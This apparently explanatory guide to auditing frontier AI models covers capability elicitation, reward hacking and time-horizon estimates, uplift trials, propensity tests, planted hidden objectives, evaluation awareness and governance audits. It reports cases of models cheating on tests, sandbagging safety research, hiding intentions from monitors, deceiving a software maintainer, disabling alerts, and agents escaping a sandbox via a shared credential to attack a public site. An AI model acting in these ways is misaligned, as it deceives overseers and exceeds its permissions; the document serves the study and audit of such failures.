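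Developers should give authorised testers a version of the model that doesn't refuse, rather than leave them to trick the ordinary version into complying, because the tricks may fail on some tasks or make the answers worse. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model and a "railfree" version, which apparently had its restrictions removed. The auditor should still compare the two versions on harmless tasks, in case the training that removed the refusals also changed the model's skill.

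Anthropic checked its dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6 for hidden refusals. According to the company's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, it drew 1,000 transcripts at random from tests of the final model, two partly trained versions and a "helpful-only" version. Another Claude model then searched them for refusals, deliberate mistakes and unusually unhelpful answers. This takes little work and can find obvious problems, but a grader from the same model family may miss some, so people should read a sample too.

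To test a claim about safeguards, the auditor restores the refusals and filters and has skilled testers try to get past them. In AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5, expert testers found a single method that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, and built a custom harness to apply it over longer tasks. OpenAI concludes that tests with simple prompts can miss how serious an attack becomes once someone automates it. The report should therefore state which safeguards were on, how skilled the testers were, and how much time and money they had. It can leave out the attack method until the company has fixed the weakness.

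### When a model exploits the scoring

Reward hacking makes a score too high. For example, the flaw-finding model might find the answer file in the test environment and copy it without analysing the program. The automatic scorer would record a success, so the score would no longer be a lower bound on the skill the auditor wanted to measure.

METR calculates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time a human expert needs for each task. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

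METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 depending on how it treated reward hacking. The same problem left METR without a reliable estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a higher detected rate of cheating than any other public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

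| How METR treats the cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The estimates differ so much partly because of how the measure works. A simple version of the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log₂ t)),

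where *t* is the human time for the task, *a* reflects the model's overall skill, and *b* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon is 2^(a/b). If *b* is 0.5, raising *a* by just 1 makes the horizon four times as long. A few long tasks that move from failure to success can therefore change the estimate greatly.

Counting cheating as a failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success gives credit for the wrong skill. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The best remedy is to close the loophole, clarify the instructions and run those tasks again. If there is no time for that, the auditor should publish all the estimates, as METR did, and say which one follows the method chosen beforehand.

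METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as robust. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because a test needs some tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 had already come close to this limit. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, after the model solved some of the hardest tasks (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

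METR looks for reward hacking in transcripts using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs. Any cheating they miss will still inflate the score.

Even when a model completes test tasks without cheating, its results may exaggerate what it can do at work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter task lengths than forecasts based on METR's chart predict. METR partly agrees. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and it has found that agents do worse on messier work. The internal company data are also imperfect, because they depend on which tasks employees choose to give the model. An auditor can still use the time horizon to track skill on well-defined software tasks, but shouldn't present it as the length of an ordinary job the model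 can take over.

### Before an auditor says "cannot"

An auditor who has seen only failures should first check whether more tokens would help. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it plans to find by checking when a model stops reaching harder tasks as its token budget rises. A plateau in performance is better evidence of a model's limits than one low score, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that a time limit or a cap on steps can also cause a plateau. The auditor has to relax those restrictions before concluding that the model has reached the limit of its ability.

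The time a human needs for a task gives a rough idea of how many tokens a model will need. AISI found that the tokens required grow roughly as human time to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a human ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An auditor who stopped at 10 million tokens would have learned very little about whether those models could complete it.

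A model may also fail a few attempts by chance, even if it can do the task. If it fails ten independent attempts, the auditor can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a success rate above about 26 percent. That may be enough to conclude that the model is unreliable at the task, but not that it can't do it.

Evaluators can also learn more by giving the model a small hint at the point where it fails. If the flaw-finding model completes the attack once someone tells it which program to examine, a moderately skilled person could supply the missing step. Evaluators could then conclude only that the model can't carry out the attack alone, which is much less reassuring.

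After these checks, an auditor might write: "We tested the model with refusals removed, using two harnesses and 100 million tokens per attempt. It completed none of the 20 attacks in 300 attempts, and its progress had levelled off by 40 million tokens." Readers can then judge whether a real attacker might do better. If the auditor wrote only that the model "cannot" complete the attacks, readers could also miss the possibility that cheaper tokens or a better harness will change the result next year.

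### Comparing a result with a danger threshold

Companies' safety policies usually set capability thresholds above which a model requires stronger protection. The Frontier Model Forum describes a process in which the developer tests whether a model has crossed a threshold and, if it has, assesses whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Many thresholds are described in words rather than numbers, such as giving novices meaningful help with a biological weapon, so a test score can't be compared with them directly.

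An auditor can begin by asking experts which steps usually stop people from causing the harm. The auditor then finds tests that represent those steps and decides what result would count as crossing the threshold. Some tests may represent a step poorly. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of hacking exercises that may measure puzzle-solving more than the ability to attack real systems. Passing a test of one step doesn't prove that the model could help someone through all of them. Failing it is more informative if the step is essential and the auditor has tried seriously to elicit the skill.

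It also recommends repeating results that fall close to a threshold. A wide interval may still be enough for a decision if all of it lies well below the danger level. METR put the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max between 75 and 350 minutes and still judged it a low-risk improvement on earlier models. METR considered the risks of a model automating AI research and of one spreading copies of itself beyond human control.

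METR could not use the time horizon in this way for GPT-5.6 Sol. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This judgement is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than an independent measurement well below the threshold would be. OpenAI also had the right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, although METR says the company's review did not change any of its conclusions.

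A threshold for AI research may require evidence about the company as well as the model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on METR's investigation of whether Anthropic's models were speeding up their own development. METR estimated that capabilities on well-defined tasks were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that figure very uncertain. Employees had estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

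After reading her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Whether others agree will depend on how they interpret "dramatic". If the threshold were a doubling of speed, METR's range would include values above and below it. Outsiders also can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

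### Human-uplift trials

A human-uplift trial tests whether people accomplish more with a model than without it. Researchers randomly assign participants to use either AI or ordinary resources such as the internet, then compare the groups. Carro and colleagues classify these trials separately from capability evaluations because the trials measure how the AI's help affects people. Many danger thresholds concern that effect, so a well-run trial can be more relevant than a test of the model's biology knowledge.

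The biggest problem with quizzes is that they leave out practical skill. A novice may receive a correct answer and still contaminate a sample, or may not know which question to ask. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a physical laboratory with 153 novices, who attempted a series of tasks that together represented part of the work of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use AI models.

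The main result was that 5.2 percent of the AI group and 6.6 percent of the internet group completed the core series of tasks, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. A later analysis of the combined tasks estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced success, made little difference or increased it substantially.

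So few people finished that the main comparison could detect only a very large benefit. If 6.6 percent of people succeed without AI, a trial with groups of this size has an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement only if AI raises the rate to about 22 percent or more. The result is good evidence against a dramatic effect under the trial's conditions, but weak evidence against a modest one.

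The participants also used models from mid-2025, which were much less capable than the frontier models of late 2026, so an auditor can't use the null result to show that a newer model is below a threshold. Repeating the trial for every release would be slow and expensive, and the model might be out of date before the results appeared. It would be more practical to run occasional trials and give the same models a cheaper set of tests, to learn whether the test scores predict how much the models help people. Until such evidence exists, a high score on a biology test is a reason for caution, and a low one is reassuring only if the auditor has tried hard to raise it.

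## Testing how a model tends to behave

The flaw-finding model might be able to break into a neighbouring server while checking one company's program. A propensity test measures how often it would do so if nobody told it to, and that rate depends heavily on the situation.

The model may also recognise that it is being tested. This normally matters little in a capability test, because a model trained to score well will try hard anyway. In an honesty test, however, a model that recognises the test can pass by being honest only until the test ends, so a good result is harder to interpret than a bad one.

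### Why one rate is not enough

If a share *wₛ* of a model's use falls in situation *s*, and the model misbehaves there at rate *rₛ*, its overall rate is

R = Σ wₛ rₛ.

These invented figures show how often the flaw-finding model exceeds its permissions:

| Situation | Share of real use | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The task goes smoothly | 90% | 0.1% |
| A permission blocks the obvious route | 9% | 2% |
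| The task has no permitted solution | 1% | 20% |

The overall rate is 0.47 percent. A tester who ran each situation equally often would get 7.4 percent, almost sixteen times as much, without making any mistake. Testers have good reason to concentrate on the situations where models misbehave, but they should then report a separate rate for each situation. Usually only the company knows what share of actual use each situation makes up.

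Small changes in wording can also affect how a model behaves. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a model that sometimes gave auditors falsified measurements or broke an explicit promise not to use a forbidden tool. The goal in the system prompt strongly affected how often it deceived people. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the US think tank CSIS, lists memory, tools and an assigned role as other things that can change a model's behaviour.

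CheatBench, a test by the Center for AI Safety, measures how often models take shortcuts such as looking up a hidden answer key. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 78 percent for Grok. Mantas Mazeika, one of the test's developers, says that an instruction like "Do your own work" can sometimes control the cheating. Customers who word their instructions differently from CheatBench's may therefore see different rates.

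### Scripted scenarios

In a scripted scenario, the tester writes a situation in which misbehaviour would help the model reach a goal, gives the model the tools it needs, and runs the scenario many times. Comparing the results with those from a version without this incentive shows whether the incentive affected the model's behaviour.

Anthropic used a fictional alignment project at an AI company to test for covert sabotage, in which a model secretly changes the work instead of refusing it or raising a concern. In related tests, several models intervened without permission but disclosed what they had done. The scoring has to separate covert sabotage from disclosed intervention, because people can correct an intervention they know about.

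Fixed scripts let auditors compare one model with the next. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, lists several that the company used on GPT-6.2. They test whether agents get round an explicit denial, conceal obstacles from users, or obey unauthorised requests from other agents. Such scripts cover only failures that somebody has already thought of. They also go out of date, because newer models may detect that an environment is artificial when earlier models did not.

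### Auditing agents

An auditing agent is an AI model that invents and varies test scenarios itself. Anthropic released a widely used tool of this kind, Petri, in October 2025. A person describes a concern in plain language, such as "see whether the model hides a mistake from its user". The auditing agent then writes a system prompt, plays the user and makes up the results of the target model's tool calls. It can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A third model, the judge, scores the transcripts, and people read the worst ones.

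In Anthropic's first trial, some models tried to report wrongdoing even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as a company putting sugar in sweets. The models may have been responding more to a familiar story pattern than to the harm involved. A person writing test scripts by hand might never have thought to try a harmless offence.

Invented tool results can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, added a check for unrealistic steps by the auditing agent. A later extension of Petri for coding work produced transcripts that several models could not reliably distinguish from records of real coding sessions.

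OpenAI gives its own auditing agents a lot of computing power and lets them change the task after each response. The agents found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. These discoveries are valuable, but they don't show how common the failures are, because an agent that keeps changing the task until something goes wrong will find failures far more often than ordinary users do. OpenAI therefore confirms a finding and turns it into a fixed test, which can measure how often the failure occurs under the test's conditions.

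### The search for planted flaws

Auditors can check how well their methods work by testing them on a model with a known flaw. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it believed would get a high score from the reward model, the software that rates answers during training. First they taught it about invented biases in such software, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model also exploited others that the training had never rewarded, which suggests that it had learned a general aim rather than only the specific behaviours that were rewarded.

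Four teams who knew nothing about the flaw had three days to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and it failed. Because only one team had such limited access, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of access, but it supports giving auditors more than a public account.

In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, gave the same problem to an AI investigator. The investigator found the hidden aim in 13 percent of its investigations. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the rate rose to 42 percent. A separate agent held many short conversations with each model and found seven of ten planted behaviours.

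Repeating an investigation helps less than the 13 percent success rate might suggest. If ten investigations were independent, at least one would reach the right answer about 75 percent of the time, but someone would still have to tell it apart from the wrong ones. The human teams also knew there was something to find, whereas an auditor of a commercial model doesn't know whether there is and may stop too early.

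### Reasoning traces and model internals

Reasoning traces are useful only as long as the model keeps writing down its intentions. METR credits OpenAI with not training GPT-5.6 Sol against its chain of thought, since punishing a model for admitting bad intentions could teach it to leave them out. Similarly, Mazeika argues that when a model is trained under monitoring, avoiding the monitor may be the easiest way to earn its reward.

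Testers can also change a model's activations to see how its behaviour changes. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it located internal patterns associated with recognising a test and suppressed them. In some tests the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. This suggests that recognising tests had been improving its behaviour, although suppressing a pattern can also have other effects on the model. Researchers also have to find these patterns from examples they already understand, so the method may miss a form of deception nobody has seen before.

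The EU's code of practice gives developers a legal reason to work on these problems. It calls for elicitation methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its testers, and for safety margins that allow for uncertainty (Apollo Research, 2026).

### Records from real use

Real conversations lack the artificial details that can reveal a test to a model. A company can search them for misbehaviour or use them to test a new model before release. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.5 write a new final answer to each. OpenAI warns that usage changes over time and that it can't accurately recreate every context.

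Tasks with tools are harder to replay, because the new model may run a command that the old one didn't, so its result was never recorded. OpenAI uses another model to simulate the missing result from a snapshot of the files. If the simulated result is inconsistent, the tested model can recognize that the setting is artificial, even when the task came from a real user.

Searching the records finds behaviour that really happened. In one case, a user told an OpenAI agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. Someone writing test scenarios probably wouldn't have thought of that misunderstanding. But a search finds only what the monitors can recognise, and the work of OpenAI's researchers isn't typical of other customers'.

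Monitors missed a more worrying case in 2026. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* recounts it from OpenAI's own report. Researchers noticed that Astra abandoned working solutions on safety tasks and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. They then tested it on matched tasks, described as either safety research or capabilities work. Astra met about 10 percent of the hidden marking criteria under the safety description and about 16 percent under the capabilities description. Its reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to do worse.

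This looks like sandbagging, but the motive is unclear. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, thinks Astra may have treated the tasks as suspicious and avoided refusing openly. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits his explanation. Either way, a company that relied on Astra for safety research would get worse work without knowing it. The case also shows how the methods can support each other, because the staff found the problem in real use and the matched tasks then measured it.

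### What a clean result rules out

The formula for planning attacks on a safeguard, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also shows what an auditor can conclude from *n* independent runs without a failure. Setting it to 0.05 gives the highest rate of misbehaviour *p* that is still reasonably compatible with that result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 300 clean runs, this 95 percent upper bound is about 1 percent.

| Clean runs | Upper bound | Failures still possible in a million comparable uses |
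|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The true number of failures may be zero, since the bound is only the highest number the auditor has not ruled out. Ten thousand rude answers in a million might be acceptable, but even ten attacks on a real network in a million would be too many.

The bound also assumes that the judge detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, 300 runs with no detected failures give a bound of 2 percent. Running ten scripts thirty times each gives even weaker evidence, because it mainly tests ten situations.

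The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the tests resemble real use. If they leave out situations that make up 2 percent of use, a 1 percent bound on the failure rate applies only to the other 98 percent, and the model could fail in nearly 3 percent of all uses. More runs of the same tests would not cover the missing situations, so an auditor with money left should usually spend it on testing new situations.

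### Evaluation awareness and GPT-5.5

Recognising a test is one form of metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will judge its answer. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced alignment test results.

Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, after learning that a high score might lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The earlier GPT-5 had sometimes underperformed to keep its capabilities. GPT-5.5 showed almost no underperformance, scoring 100 percent on two sets of questions and 99.6 percent on a third task.

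Apollo also read the reasoning traces. According to OpenAI, it found that 52 percent of the samples with the incentive showed moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with 0 percent of the samples without the incentive. The incentive itself therefore probably made the model suspect a test.

The result is good evidence that GPT-5.5 doesn't sandbag whenever it has an apparent reason to. It can't show what the model would do if it believed the threat was real, because a model that recognised that it was being tested and gave the expected answers would get the same scores as one that never sandbags.

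The samples without visible suspicion help a little. Even if every error on the third task came from these samples, which make up 48 percent of the total, their error rate would be only about 0.8 percent. But a model can suspect a test without writing that it does, and these samples may differ from the others in other ways. A better test would hide the incentive in a long, ordinary document and check whether the suspicion disappears while the scores stay high.

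A fall in visible suspicion of being tested is equally hard to interpret. Apollo found less of it in GPT-5.6 Sol but cautioned, Forkast reports, that the model might be less aware of tests or might only show its awareness less. Forkast concludes that the model has learned not to show its awareness, because it reasons about grading more often than its predecessor at equal effort. That is possible, but reasoning openly about grading doesn't prove that the model also reasons about tests without showing it.

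Awareness of being tested doesn't always make models look better. OpenAI found that models which often metagame respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This may depend on what a model thinks a test is for. If it thinks the test is a hacking contest, for example, it might ignore a warning that it would obey on a customer's computer. Models that did better on the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests could still help to compare models even though the rates they measured were wrong.

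### The UK AISI runs of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s cyber tests of July 2026, in which agents acted against real systems, also provide evidence about how models tend to behave. AISI ran the hacking exercise 122 times, using seven models with the cyber filters off. Its *Incident Report* traces the 19 unsanctioned actions to ten of those runs. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to win over its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent deceiving a real person over a sustained period without specific instructions to do so.

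Ten in 122 is 8.2 percent, but this is not a rate for any one model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The share for Mythos 5 alone is 21 percent. With fewer runs of Mythos 5 and more of the other five models, the overall figure would have been lower even if every model had behaved the same.

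The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left messages and accounts on a public site, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity, so counting them separately overstates how many times the problem arose.

Ordinary use differs from the test in several ways that probably matter. Customers don't get these models with the filters off, and few of them ask for a break-in. Some of the test's instructions were also faulty and led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. In the earlier invented example, such tasks made up only 1 percent of use but had by far the highest rate. But in some runs the agent acted this way even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that they were acting on the real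 world. If they thought they were in a simulation, the runs may overstate how badly they would treat people they knew to be real.

The runs show that the behaviour is possible without anyone asking for deception. An auditor can use them to choose what to test next, starting by repeating the exercise with the filters on, correct instructions and a simulated internet.

### METR's proposal for alignment assessments

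In October 2026, METR proposed assessing alignment from inside an AI company and asked for access like an employee's. The version OpenAI agreed to in November covers only one large reinforcement learning run. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR is also to look for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can draw its own samples from the run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records, and repeat its searches and experiments as it learns more.

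This access lets auditors estimate how much misbehaviour the monitors miss. Suppose METR read 2,000 random transcripts and found 40 cases of misbehaviour, of which the monitors had flagged 30. The monitors would have caught about three quarters of the cases that careful readers can recognise. Reading only the flagged transcripts couldn't produce that estimate. Checkpoints would then help show when the behaviour began and whether later training removed it.

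The assessment could therefore support a conclusion like "this run produced these kinds of misbehaviour, at about these rates, and the monitors missed about a quarter of them". If METR found nothing, it could put an upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour for the transcripts it sampled, subject to the same conditions as any other clean result. The conclusion could not extend to other training runs or to staff's later use of the finished model. The broader access METR proposes might support such conclusions, if it included records of that use.

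Outsiders can conclude much less when they have only documents to work from. Also in October, METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's August risk report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the company's internal report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions. Reviewers working this way can find weak steps in the company's argument, but they have to take the underlying observations on trust.

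### Whether tests can rule out concealed aims

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) describes a scheming AI as one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A capable schemer would behave well in any test it recognised, which is the main reason to doubt that behavioural tests can ever rule out such goals.

An essay from Redwood Research makes the argument in terms of probability. Passing a test is reassuring only if a misaligned model would probably have failed it. If *p* is the probability of a concealed aim before the test, *d* is the chance that the test would detect it, and a well-aligned model always passes, the probability after a pass is

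p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

If the probability starts at 10 percent, a pass lowers it to 1.1 percent when *d* is 90 percent, but only to 7.2 percent when *d* is 30 percent. Redwood argues in its essay that *d* is high only if the model lacks the skill to evade detection and training hasn't hidden the misbehaviour without removing it.

The second condition is a practical concern. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo trained the model o3 not to act covertly, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. The trained model also recognised tests more often, which the researchers found accounted for some of the improvement. METR warned in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that it could become more concerned if future models visibly misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that misbehaviour which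 testers can readily see and train away is the easy case, and that little evidence so far rules out a harder one.

One reply is that a misaligned model would have to fool every method. An essay on Anthropic's research blog hypothesises that if an early human-level system were misaligned enough to do irreversible harm, some known technique could probably reveal the problem in time. Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current AI systems don't game their tasks to pursue any very long-term goal. If so, the argument about perfect concealment applies more to future models than to those of 2026.

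Both sides may be right about different models. If a model reveals its misbehaviour in its reasoning and simple monitors catch it, it is probably not concealing a consistent plan. But OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned, in a statement quoted by NPR, that models are becoming too aware of their situation for anyone to test how they behave when they think nobody is watching.

Auditors can at least try to measure *d*. Redwood's essay suggests checking whether the model is capable of fooling the tests. For example, an auditor could order the flaw-finding model to plant a weakness in a program without being caught, then see whether the usual tests and monitors notice. If the model fails even when told to try, a clean result from those tests is stronger evidence. But the model might fail on purpose, so the auditor needs the same defences against sandbagging as in any other capability test. Auditors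 can also estimate *d* by checking how often their methods find flaws that researchers trained into a model, though these may be easier to find than flaws that arose by themselves. Until auditors know how far these estimates apply to real concealed aims, they can report that they found no sign of one and how likely their methods were to find planted ones, but not that the model has none.

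## Examining the company's decisions and safeguards

No test can yet rule out that a model has a concealed aim, so safety depends a lot on who may use the model, who monitors it and who can stop it. A governance audit examines these arrangements by asking of each rule whether it exists, whether it is adequate, whether people followed it and whether it worked. A company may do well on some of these questions and badly on others.

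### Four questions about one rule

Suppose the company behind the flaw-finding model has a rule of "no release before the risk review is complete".

| Question | Records | Interviews | Samples and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule exist? | The policy in force on the day, with its approval and any exceptions | Release managers explain the rule in their own words | Several teams' working instructions, to see whether they match the policy |
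| Is it adequate? | Definitions of "release" and "complete"; the list of people who can overrule a review | Reviewers describe what would make them say no | Awkward cases, such as a launch to staff only or a new tool for an old model |
| Did people follow it? | Deployment logs and dated sign-offs | Engineers who put the model into service | Every release in the past year |
| Did it work? | Later incidents; changes made because of a review | Staff who objected to a release | Outsiders repeat some reviews; a drill tries to release a dummy model without a sign-off |

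Even if everyone obeys the rule, its wording can hide large gaps in its design. If "release" means only a public launch, staff could use the unfiltered model for months before anyone reviewed it. If "complete" means only that the reviewers have finished writing, the company could release a model they had advised against.

To find out whether people obeyed it, the auditor has to start from the deployment logs and look for a review that matches each release. Starting from the file of completed reviews would never expose a release that skipped its review. Sampling can also miss violations. If three of 60 releases broke the rule, a random sample of 20 would miss all three with probability

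(40 × 39 × 38) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 0.29.

It is better to check all 60 releases and use sampling only for larger sets of records, such as thousands of access permissions.

It is harder to tell whether the rule worked, because reviewers can finish on time and still miss the danger. The auditor can give outside specialists the same evidence, without the original conclusion, and see whether they reach a similar one. The drill with a dummy model tests whether anything blocks a release that lacks a sign-off. If the dummy goes live, the rule works only when people remember it. The auditor should also look for reviews that delayed or changed a release, because sixty approvals in a row could mean either that the company builds its models carefully or that the reviewers approve everything.

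### From thresholds to the boardroom

Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning for stronger non-profit control of OpenAI, found that the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, contained no safeguards for models at the Critical level, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level. By September 2026 the company had classed its model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity without updating the framework. OpenAI did protect Astra, for example by isolating its test environments and strengthening the encryption of its weights. But an auditor would have had no standard, written in advance, for judging whether these protections were enough.

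Rules for released products can also leave out models that only staff use. The model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. An auditor can use records of computing power to list every model the company is running, then ask who approved any that the safety team doesn't know about.

Auditing information security requires practical tests as well as document review. The agents in the July tests had no direct internet connection and installed software through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many research workloads shared one credential for this store. In May, agents began using it to leave messages for one another, without exploiting any vulnerability. A tester inside the sandbox, instructed to get out, would have had a better chance of finding this problem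 than a reviewer looking at a network diagram, who might have approved the arrangement.

An auditor could also ask many questions about the incident handling described in OpenAI's report. On 27 June a monitoring tool warned of unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a hacking test, and saw that they were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed Artifactory, and responders found that the agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had built a new message board and reached the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging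 Face disclosed it.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule for its most severe alerts. If the staff on call can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An auditor could compare the time of each such alert in one quarter with the time of the pause. The alerts that staff dismissed also need review, because calling an alert false is the easiest way to keep a test running. A few unannounced test alerts would show how staff respond in the middle of the night. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That would have helped only if the team had then stopped the test, which the responders in June did not do.

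Warnings also have to reach people with the authority to act. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board in early July. An auditor would ask whether anyone had tried to warn them, and what happened to anyone who did.

Staff need a channel for reporting such concerns, if necessary to the board or someone outside the company, without risking their jobs. The auditor can send a test report through this channel, follow real complaints to their outcome, and check whether the people who complained later lost pay or responsibilities. Confidential interviews are essential, because an empty complaints file may mean that staff have no concerns or that they are afraid to write them down.

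At OpenAI, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had formally requested two delays and met no resistance. This is better evidence of authority than a clause in a charter, though an auditor would still check which models were involved and whether their release dates moved. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee's part-time members have their own staff to help oversee the company. Kolter was the only Foundation director who didn't sit on the company's board. The minutes and briefing papers should show whether the committee knew about the June alert when tests resumed on 7 July, because it couldn't have intervened that week without knowing.

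### Which text applied on which date

A policy needs a version lock, as a model does, because the company can change the text and keep the name. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and included an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

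Suppose an auditor finds that Anthropic kept training a dangerous model before adequate safeguards were ready. This would have broken the company's policy on 20 February, but might not have a week later, under the revised version. The auditor would also need different evidence under the newer version, because its conditions depend partly on rivals' progress, which Anthropic can only estimate. If a training run started in January and ended in March, the auditor would have to check each decision against the version in force that day.

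The policy changed several times in 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. According to Anthropic's change log, version 3.2 of 29 April gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, the power to approve outside reviewers of its risk reports. Choosing a reviewer without the trust's approval would therefore have broken this rule on 10 May but not on 20 April.

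A company could turn a violation into compliance by rewriting its policy, so an auditor should save the full text of each version with its dates, and record any internal guidance on how to interpret it. The audit report should also mention when the company has weakened a rule.

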